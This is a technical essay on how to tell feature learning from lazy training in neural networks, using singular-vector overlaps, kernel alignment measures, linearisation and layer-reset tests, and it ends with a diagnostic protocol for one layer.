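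*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) notes that the spectral condition applies only at fixed depth. *Extending μP* (2026) applies the condition to other optimisers but still requires a batch size that does not grow with width. Liu and Gu cite earlier work in which the condition failed to ensure feature learning in state-space models such as Mamba.

### Two updates of equal size

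A square Gaussian layer of width $n$ whose entries have variance $1/n$ has a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt n$ and a spectral norm of about 2. If its input is an activation vector $h$ of length $\sqrt n$, typical entries of both $h$ and the output have size 1.

The first update is $\Delta W = u h^\top/\sqrt n$, where $u$ is a random unit vector. It has rank one and spectral norm 1, and its right singular vector points along $h$. It changes the output by $\sqrt n\,u$, so a typical output entry changes by about 1. The second update is Gaussian noise with Frobenius norm 1, the same as the first. Its entries have a standard deviation of $1/n$, and it changes a typical output entry by only $1/\sqrt n$.

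| | Aligned rank-one update | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm relative to $W_0$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Spectral norm | 1 | $2/\sqrt n$ |
| Predicted overlap between neighbours in the bulk | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Change in a typical output entry, $n=1{,}000$ | 1 | 0.032 |
| Change in a typical output entry, $n=10{,}000$ | 1 | 0.010 |

The overlap in the third row comes from applying the first-order formula to two singular values separated by the average distance, $2/n$. The formula depends on the update only through the numbers $u_i^\top \Delta W v_j$. For the noise, these have a standard deviation of $1/n$. For the aligned update, each is the product of a component of $u$ and a component of the direction of $h$. Both components have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so their product also has a standard deviation of $1/n$. The formula therefore predicts the same average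 mixing for both updates at every width, as long as $u$ and $h$ are independent of $W_0$.

The singular values also do little to distinguish the two updates. A rank-one update of strength 1 is exactly at the threshold for leaving the bulk, so neither update produces a clear spectral outlier. But the first update changes the output by about the output's own length at any width, while the effect of the second disappears as the layer gets wider. Losing the bulk diagonal is therefore not evidence of feature learning.

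The effect of the rank-one update depends on its direction as well as its strength. If we turn its right singular vector until it is perpendicular to $h$, the norms and the expected overlaps stay the same, but the update no longer changes the output for $h$. The original update changes a typical output entry by 0.32 for an input whose activation vector has a cosine of 0.32 with $h$, as two unrelated inputs can have after a ReLU. We cannot distinguish these cases using the overlap matrix between $W_0$ and $W$.

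The width of the band around the diagonal is more informative than the loss of the diagonal. Noise whose norm is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the initial weights' norm changes the output by the same fraction, and around a singular value of 1 it produces a band with a half-width of about $0.48\,\varepsilon^2 n$ places. In a layer of width 10,000, a half-width of one place means the output changes by about 1.4%, and 500 places means about 32%. If gradient noise accumulated to 32% of the initial norm, the activations would change enough to count as feature learning in the sense of Yang and colleagues, even though the layer had learned nothing.

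### Features that change while the overlaps do not

Unchanged overlaps are no better as evidence that features stayed the same. The clearest case is a layer whose weights never move. Haas and colleagues split the change in a layer's output into two parts:

$$\Delta(Wh) = \Delta W\,h + W_0\,\Delta h,$$

where $h$ is the incoming activation after training. The first part comes from the layer's own update, and the second from changes in earlier layers. If $\Delta W=0$, the overlap matrix is the identity, but the second part can still be large. Overlaps can only be evidence about what a layer's own weights contributed.

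A layer's own update can also change its output without rotating any of its singular vectors. Suppose the incoming activations lie along the top right singular vector and training raises the top singular value from 2 to 4. The output doubles, but both overlap matrices remain the identity. This is unlikely at the start of training from random weights, because an activation vector then overlaps with any one singular vector only about as much as a random vector would. It is more plausible later in training, since the leading singular vectors in Yunis's networks settled early. It is also plausible in fine-tuning, where inputs already align with some of the pretrained layer's leading singular vectors.

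Training can change a layer's outputs without producing a spectral outlier. For example, an independent, aligned update of strength 0.8 changes a typical output entry by 0.8 but produces no outlier, because the threshold is 1. Lauditi and colleagues define the BBP time as the first training step at which a singular value leaves the bulk. The activations start to change before then, so the absence of an outlier early in training does not show that training is lazy. In their deep linear networks, the BBP time varied much less across widths under μP than under the neural tangent parametrization.

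Training can even erase a layer's response to an input without producing an outlier. If $v$ is a random unit vector and

$$W = W_0 - (W_0v)\,v^\top,$$

then the output for any input along $v$ is zero. This update has a strength of about 1, well below the 2.41 that an update opposing the layer's response needs to create an outlier. The right overlap matrix does record the change, but in its last column. The vector $v$ is now a right singular vector with singular value 0, and its overlaps with the old vectors are all chance-sized. A random square matrix already has singular values close to zero, so one more is hard to notice. Counting new directions among only the top ten singular vectors would miss this one.

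Weight decay creates the opposite mismatch, moving the weights far without changing their direction. If decay alone shrinks a layer to 37% of its initial size, the weights have moved by 63% of their initial norm. In a layer of width 1,000, the aligned update of strength 1 moves them by only 3%. Yet the decayed layer is a multiple of $W_0$, so every overlap keeps its initial value. The layer's outputs shrink, which counts as a change in activations, but their pattern stays the same. If a normalisation step then restores their length, the decay has no effect on the rest of the network. In this case the overlaps are a better guide to feature learning than the distance between the weights, because the layer has gained no new direction.

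### Why lazy updates also line up with the data

A match between the leading right singular vectors of $\Delta W$ and the main directions of the activations shows that the data influenced the update, because random noise has no preferred direction. Comparing $\Delta W$ with the activations therefore seems to avoid the problem of noise in the bulk. However, the same match occurs in lazy training, so it does not show that the update changed the features.

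If training consists of gradient steps on examples $k$, the total update is

$$\Delta W = -\sum_k \eta_k\, g_k h_k^\top,$$

where $h_k$ is the incoming activation at that step, $g_k$ the gradient with respect to the layer's output and $\eta_k$ the learning rate. Every right singular vector of $\Delta W$ with a non-zero singular value is a combination of the vectors $h_k$. In lazy training, these vectors barely move from their initial values, so $\Delta W$ lines up with features that the network had before training began.

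The update can also have clear outliers before any feature has changed. Yang and colleagues found low stable ranks in the activations and gradients of their randomly initialised networks, and an update built from both is also concentrated in a few singular directions.

The low-rank part of $\Delta W$ in the lazy network of Thamm and colleagues is therefore compatible with lazy training, even if it holds what the network learned. A lazy network can fit its data by combining its initial features in new ways, and the update has to store those combinations. So structure in $\Delta W$ is evidence that the layer responded to the data, but one also needs the size of the update to conclude that the layer's features changed.

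### A perfect student that looks random

Thamm and colleagues point out that if a student network perfectly copies a teacher network with random weights, the student still passes every test for randomness.

The linear layer that learned a rank-one teacher in the last section shows what the overlaps would do if the teacher $W^*$ were random instead. The student again moves in a straight line from $W_0$ to the teacher:

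$$W = a\,W_0 + (1-a)\,W^*,$$

with $a$ falling from 1 to 0. If both matrices are independent and Gaussian with entries of variance $1/n$, then $W$ is Gaussian throughout. The upper edge of its bulk falls from 2 to 1.41 at the halfway point and then returns to 2. At the end, the singular values follow the same distribution as at the start, and no outlier has ever appeared.

The overlap matrix between $W_0$ and $W$ changes during training, and by the end all its entries are about the size expected by chance, because the teacher is independent of the student's initial weights. The same would happen if weight decay removed $W_0$ and gradient noise replaced it. Distinguishing the perfect student from a layer full of noise requires comparing $W$ with the teacher matrix $W^*$, which real datasets don't have.

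The outcome depends on the structure of the task. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) considers a teacher with a single direction and a student with many hidden units. When the student learns the teacher's rule, all its hidden units align with that direction. The matrix of their weight vectors, each multiplied by the unit's output weight, then has one dominant singular value. With 200,000 training examples, the first singular value was far larger than the rest, which were close to zero. With 60,000 examples, the pattern was more complicated.

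Searching for a few outliers works when the task has a few important directions. For other tasks, the absence of outliers may only mean that the solution has high rank.

### Changed features that do not help

Some researchers use the term "feature learning" only for changes that improve a network's predictions on new data. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, show that features can align with the correct answers without improving these predictions.

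They calculate what one gradient step does to a very wide network without nonlinearities. They describe each layer's features by a kernel, a table of scaled inner products between the activation vectors of the $P$ training examples. Before training, every layer has the same kernel $K$ as the inputs. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the kernel of layer $\ell$ is

$$K_\ell = K + \frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{P^2}\,K y y^\top K, \qquad d_\ell = \frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6},$$

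where $y$ lists the correct answers. The added term is a spike that depends on the relation between inputs and answers. Since $d_\ell$ is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers, the spike is 14 times stronger in the third layer than in the first.

Bhandarkar and Hanin test whether the new features help by using them in ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large coefficients. The learned features multiply every prediction by the same factor of at least 1. This partly reverses the shrinkage that the penalty causes but also amplifies noise.

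If the inputs vary equally in every direction, no learning rate or penalty makes the learned features better than a well-tuned regression on the original inputs. Learned features can help if the inputs vary much more along one direction and the answers depend on it. For example, with one training example for every five input dimensions and one direction with 11 times the variance of the others, a theorem guarantees an advantage when the squared alignment between that direction and the true rule, divided by the noise variance, is between about 0.13 and 0.48.

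These results cover one training step in a linear network, so they do not rule out a larger benefit from longer training or from nonlinear features. But they give an exact case in which training adds a strong spike that points towards the correct answers without improving the predictions.

### Which patterns remain informative

The top of the spectrum supports stronger conclusions than the bulk, and Wedin's theorem shows why. Rearranged, it gives a lower bound on the size of the update:

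$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert \ge \sin\theta_k\,(s'_k - s_{k+1}),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the largest angle between the old and new top-$k$ subspaces. Suppose that the new top singular value is 2.5, the old second one is 2, and the new top vector is nearly perpendicular to the old one. The update must then have a spectral norm of about 0.5 or more, however wide the layer is. In the bulk, the gap is about $2/n$, so even a right angle guarantees a spectral norm of only $2/n$.

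A blank first column with a shifted diagonal is good evidence of a strong new direction if the new singular value is well separated from the old ones. A shifted diagonal without a blank column suggests that training strengthened an old direction. A non-zero mean or a few extreme weights can also produce outlier singular values without learning, so both readings require checking for these.

The new direction must also affect the layer's output on the inputs that the network receives. If $s_1$ and $v_1$ are the top singular value and right singular vector of $\Delta W$, and $h$ is the layer's input, the layer's own contribution to the change in its output has a length of at least $s_1\,|v_1\cdot h|$. The other singular directions cannot cancel this effect, because the left singular vectors are perpendicular. With $s_1=2$ and a cosine of 0.5 between $v_1$ and $h$, a typical output entry in a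 square layer changes by at least about 1. Agreement between $v_1$ and the data is weak evidence alone, but strong evidence when combined with the singular value.

Changes in earlier layers could still cancel this contribution. Yang and colleagues assume that the cancellation is not perfect, and *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) still relies on similar assumptions. Perfect cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence, but partial cancellation could make the real change smaller than the bound implies.

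Reading outliers in $W$ also requires a bulk that stays in place, which is unsafe to assume for language models.

Finally, lazy training and feature learning differ in what happens as networks get wider, so a spectral norm of 0.5 in one layer of 512 units is compatible with either. Training at several widths helps to separate them. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Lauditi and colleagues, the outliers followed similar paths at every width, whereas the outliers of a lazy network would return to the bulk as the width increased.

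## Which measurements can confirm that features were learned?

Researchers use "feature learning" to mean one of three things: training changes a layer's activations, changes the network's tangent kernel, or makes the features more useful for a task. The activations and the kernel can each change without the other, and neither change guarantees more useful features. A measurement can therefore confirm feature learning in only one of these senses.

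The tangent kernel is a table with one entry for each pair of examples. For a network with a single output $f$,

$$K_{ij} = \nabla_W f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_W f(x_j),$$

where the gradients run over all the weights. The entry gives how much a small training step on example $j$ changes the output for example $i$. In lazy training the kernel stays almost constant, and Chizat and colleagues showed that the network then behaves like a kernel method, which fits the data with fixed features.

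In *Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) call training dynamically rich if it transforms the features beyond what a linear model could do, and they treat the quality of the features as a separate question.

### Rich training that learned the wrong features

To show that one can occur without the other, Nam and colleagues encoded a digit label in the first ten pixels of each handwritten-digit image. The label was correct in the training images and random in the test images. A network could therefore fit the training data using either those ten pixels or the drawn digit.

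| | All layers trained | Only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 98.7% |
| Test accuracy | 10.0% | 74.4% |
| Richness measure $D_{LR}$ (0 is richest) | 0.009 | 0.63 |

The fully trained network learned to read the ten pixels and did no better than guessing on the test images. The other network could not change its hidden features, so it relied on random features of the whole image, which still worked on the test images. Reading the ten pixels worked very well on the training data, so whether features are useful depends on the data used to judge them.

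The measure in the last row requires neither labels nor test accuracy. It compares the activations entering the last layer with the network's own outputs. For $n$ inputs, let $A$ be the $n \times n$ table of inner products between the activation vectors, and $B$ the same table for the output vectors, both after subtracting the means. Then

$$D_{LR} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(AB)}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}.$$

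The fraction is the centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two tables are proportional. $D_{LR}$ is 0 when the last hidden layer contains only the directions needed to produce the outputs. Ten balanced classes require nine directions, so if the activations varied equally in 100 directions that include those nine, $D_{LR}$ would be 0.70. The calculation takes less than a minute on a laptop for a last hidden layer of about 1,000 units.

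An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.031 with true labels and 0.034 with completely shuffled labels, although its test accuracy fell from 95.0% to 9.5%. Rich dynamics therefore do not require a learnable relation between images and labels.

$D_{LR}$ is limited because it uses only the trained network. A pretrained classifier whose activations already match its classes would score near 0 before fine-tuning changed any weights. The measure also covers only the last hidden layer. Nam and colleagues found it difficult to tell lazy from rich training in earlier layers.

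### Measuring the change in activations

The most direct test runs the same inputs through the network before and after training. Let the columns of $H_0$ and $H$ be a layer's activation vectors at those two times. The relative change is

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert H-H_0\rVert_F}{\lVert H_0\rVert_F}.$$

Measuring $\delta$ takes two forward passes per input and a copy of all the initial weights. Two unrelated ReLU activation vectors of equal length typically have a cosine of 0.32, so $\delta = 1.17$. A $\delta$ of 0.1 would be a modest change, and a $\delta$ near 1 would mean that little of the original pattern remains.

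Because $\delta$ includes changes passed on from earlier layers, it should be accompanied by the layer's own contribution,

$$\delta_{\text{own}} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,H_{\text{in}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_0\,H_{\text{in}}\rVert_F},$$

where $H_{\text{in}}$ holds the incoming activations after training. Both numbers also respond to a mere change of scale, such as the shrinkage from weight decay. The cosine between the old and new activation vectors removes this effect.

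### Comparing kernels before and after training

Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2023), in *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, compare inner products between examples instead of the activations themselves. With $R = H^\top H$, their representation alignment is

$$RA = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(R\,R_0)}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert R_0\rVert_F},$$

and their tangent kernel alignment $KA$ is the same formula with $K$ in place of $R$. Values near 1 mean that training left the relations between examples almost unchanged. ReLU activations share a positive mean that can keep $RA$ high, so it is safer to subtract the mean first, as CKA does.

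$R$ takes little computation, but $K$ needs a gradient for every example. For a model with a billion weights and 1,000 examples, storing the gradients would take 4 terabytes. A single fully connected layer is much easier, because its gradient for one example is $g h^\top$. Its share of the tangent kernel is therefore

$$K^{\text{layer}}_{ij} = (g_i\cdot g_j)\,(h_i\cdot h_j),$$

where $h_i$ is the activation vector that enters the layer and $g_i$ is the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the layer's output. The formula also shows that this kernel can change when the layer's activations do not, since $g_i$ depends on the later layers.

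A kernel doesn't change when all of a layer's activation vectors are rotated in the same way. If training rotated them like this, $RA$ would stay at 1 while $\delta$ could reach 1.4. This invariance is often an advantage, because the next layer can undo the rotation and leave the network's function unchanged.

A kernel can change without learning, however. Nam and colleagues trained a network with a tiny learning rate and strong weight decay. Its accuracy stayed at about 10%, but the CKA between its initial and final kernels fell from 1.0 to 0.20. In a ReLU network without biases, uniform shrinkage would only rescale the kernel, leaving CKA unchanged, so the biases probably caused the fall. $D_{LR}$ rose from 0.59 to 1.0, which correctly indicated that the network had not become richer.

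In another experiment, they divided the training targets by a factor $\alpha$, which makes training lazier as $\alpha$ grows. Between $\alpha=0.2$ and $\alpha=20$, $D_{LR}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.56, but similarity to the initial kernel stayed about the same (0.07 and 0.05). They conclude that only their measure detected the change in laziness. But the low similarities mean that the kernel moved far from its initial state in both runs, so neither was lazy by the kernel definition. The results differ because $D_{LR}$ tests whether the features collapsed onto the outputs, while kernel similarity tests whether they changed at all.

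### Linearising one layer

Thamm and colleagues apply the linearisation test to a single layer. They replace the network by its first-order approximation around that layer's initial weights:

$$\tilde f_W(x) = f_{W_0}(x) + (W-W_0)\cdot\nabla_W f_W\big|_{W_0}(x).$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the products. Because the other layers keep their trained weights, the comparison isolates one layer. The layer is lazy if $\tilde f$ is nearly as accurate as the full network and rich if $\tilde f$ is much worse.

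In the CIFAR-10 classifier with three hidden layers, the second hidden layer moved steadily from rich to lazy as the output scale $\alpha$ grew. The first layer tended to be richer and the third lazier. The output layer would be lazy at every $\alpha$ whatever happened in training, because the class scores are a linear function of the output weights and linearising them around those weights doesn't change them.

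Thamm and colleagues warn that linearisation can take a lot of computation in large networks. Automatic differentiation can evaluate the formula with roughly as much computation as a few forward passes, since it needs the derivative only along the direction $W-W_0$. Training the linearised network from the start would follow the original definition of laziness more closely, but it takes far more computation.

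The test can also miss large changes in activations. If training doubles all the weights of one layer in a ReLU network without biases, every later activation doubles, including the output. The linearised network gives the same output, so the layer counts as lazy. Comparing accuracies can hide further differences, because two networks can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Comparing their predictions example by example shows these differences and takes no extra computation.

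### Putting the initial weights back

The term $f_{W_0}(x)$ in the linearisation is the trained network with one layer reset to its initial weights. The layer-reset test measures this network's accuracy without any retraining. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced the test in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* under the name re-initialisation robustness. They call a layer ambient if resetting it barely lowers accuracy, and critical otherwise.

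In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units that classified handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. Resetting the later layers did even less damage in wider networks, but more when the task was the harder CIFAR-10 images. The distance between a layer's initial and final weights had no obvious relation to the damage from resetting it. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applies the same test to trained agents, and describes the later layers of Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers as having moved a lot even though the networks still worked after those layers were reset.

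In the lazy CIFAR-10 network of Thamm and colleagues, resetting the second hidden layer lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%, a loss of about a fifth of the network's gain over guessing. The simplest explanation is that the layer's update held useful information.

A reset can also lower accuracy because the later layers no longer match the layer below them. They adapted to the trained layer's outputs and now receive different ones. For example, suppose that a network has no nonlinearities, one layer's outputs turn by a rotation $Q$ and the next layer turns them back:

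$$W_1 = Q\,W_{1,0}, \qquad W_2 = W_{2,0}\,Q^\top .$$

The product is the same as before, so the network has learned nothing. Resetting $W_1$ alone could still ruin its output, and resetting both layers would restore it.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues replaced a layer's weights with new random numbers from the same distribution as the initial ones. In the digit network, this reduced accuracy to chance whichever layer they replaced, including layers that had tolerated a reset to their initial weights. Neither the initial nor the new random weights contained anything learned from the data, but the other layers had trained alongside the initial ones and so matched them much better.

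The opposite error occurs when a layer's features changed but other parts of the network can replace them. Residual networks are especially prone to this because each block adds its output to a copy of its input, and that copy still gets through after a reset. Many of their blocks could even be given new random weights with little loss of accuracy. Layers that can be reset individually with little effect, called ambient layers, cannot always be reset together. In a residual network with 152 layers, resetting all the ambient layers at once gave poor accuracy, although resetting a different selection of about half the layers lowered accuracy much less.

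Training with the layer fixed at $W_0$ from the start avoids the mismatch, because the other layers can adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues did this with most residual blocks at once:

| Network and data | Full training | One block reset (average) | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 layers, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 152 layers, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
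| 50 layers, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |

The entries are error rates. Training these blocks hardly mattered on CIFAR-10 but mattered more on ImageNet, where the 50-layer network did worse with untrained blocks than without them. The difference between the reset and untrained columns does not isolate mismatch, because the resets changed one block at a time. Isolating it would require freezing and resetting the same blocks.

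### How the initial weights affect laziness

The same task can produce lazier or richer training depending on the structure of $W_0$. Liu and colleagues kept the overall size of the initial weights fixed and varied their effective rank. In recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks, high-rank initial weights usually led to smaller changes during training than low-rank ones. They use the term "effective laziness" because they judge laziness by how much the network changed, not by its settings before training.

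Their theorem covers a network with two linear layers, small initial weights and inputs that vary equally in every direction. Averaged over random tasks, $KA$ is highest when the initial singular values are spread over all dimensions. Low-rank initial weights cover few directions, and a random task direction is almost perpendicular to them, so training has to add it. However, low-rank initial weights that already align with the task can make training lazier.

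A small calculation shows both effects and how much the choice of measure matters. The example network has 100 input dimensions, output weights that start at zero, and hidden weights that start extremely small with equal non-zero singular values. After training, the hidden layer has rank one and responds only to the task direction.

| Initial hidden weights | $KA$ | $RA$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 0.995 | 0.10 |
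| Rank one, random direction | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Rank one, along the task direction | 0.20 | 1 |

A high $KA$ does not prove that a hidden layer kept its features. With a full-rank start, training replaced nearly all the hidden features, yet $KA$ was almost 1. The output weights grew during training and added a term to the tangent kernel that treats all input directions equally, as the full-rank start did. Liu and colleagues also measured $RA$ and the size of the weight change, so their conclusion about rank does not depend on $KA$ alone.

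Pretrained weights have a more concentrated spectrum than random ones, which favours richer training, but they may already be aligned with the new task, which favours lazier training. The spectrum of $W_0$ alone therefore does not predict how lazy fine-tuning will be.

### A protocol for one layer

Together, the overlap matrices and the direct tests can separate explanations that look the same in any one of them.

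1. Save the initial weights of every layer and choose about 1,000 fixed inputs, some of them outside the training data.
2. After training, compute the SVDs of $W_0$, $W$ and $\Delta W$, and both overlap matrices between $W_0$ and $W$.
3. Repeat the overlaps with a null, such as $W_0$ plus Gaussian noise that has the Frobenius norm of $\Delta W$.
4. Group singular vectors whose singular values are close. Shuffle the entries of $\Delta W$ and take the largest singular value of the result as the noise level. Start a new group only where the gap is at least three times that level. By Wedin's theorem, noise of this size can turn the leading group by at most 30°, so its subspace overlap stays above 0.75.
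5. Compute $\delta$, $\delta_{\text{own}}$ and the centred $RA$ on the fixed inputs.
6. Measure the accuracy of the full network, the linearised one and the one with the layer reset. If batch normalisation follows the layer, recompute its stored averages after the reset.
7. Remove the leading singular components of $\Delta W$, and compare the loss of accuracy with that from removing an equally large part of its bulk.
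8. Fix the layer at $W_0$ and retrain the other layers.

In a layer that started from random weights, step 4 will usually put the whole bulk into one group, so the individual entries inside that group don't affect the conclusion.

| Overlaps and $\Delta W$ | Activations | Interventions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk diagonal blurred, as in the null | small change | reset harmless | mostly noise |
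| Unchanged | large $\delta$, small $\delta_{\text{own}}$ | reset harmless | earlier layers changed the features |
| Unchanged, but larger singular values | large $\delta_{\text{own}}$ | reset harmful | the layer strengthened old directions |
| Leading directions in $\Delta W$ only | small change | reset harmful, linearised network accurate | lazy learning with the initial features |
| New leading direction in $W$ | large $\delta_{\text{own}}$, low $RA$ | removing it hurts more than removing bulk | new features that the network uses |
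| New leading direction in $W$ | large $\delta_{\text{own}}$, low $RA$ | reset harmless | new features that the network does not need |
| Rotated groups | large $\delta$, $RA$ near 1 | reset harmful, retraining repairs it | mismatch between layers |

Retraining can also repair the loss in the fifth row if other layers learn a substitute. In that case, the layer did learn features, but the network could have been trained to work without them.

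None of these measurements establishes that the features are useful beyond the training data. Establishing that requires comparing accuracy on new data with and without the layer's update, preferably including data in which likely shortcuts fail, as in the digit experiment. A second training run with shuffled labels would show which of the changes occur even when the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

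The second hidden layer of the lazy CIFAR-10 network fits the fourth row best, because only its update had non-random leading vectors and the linearised network was almost as accurate as the full one. But Thamm and colleagues did not report the change in activations or retrain the other layers after the reset, so mismatch could account for some of the 8.1 points the network lost.
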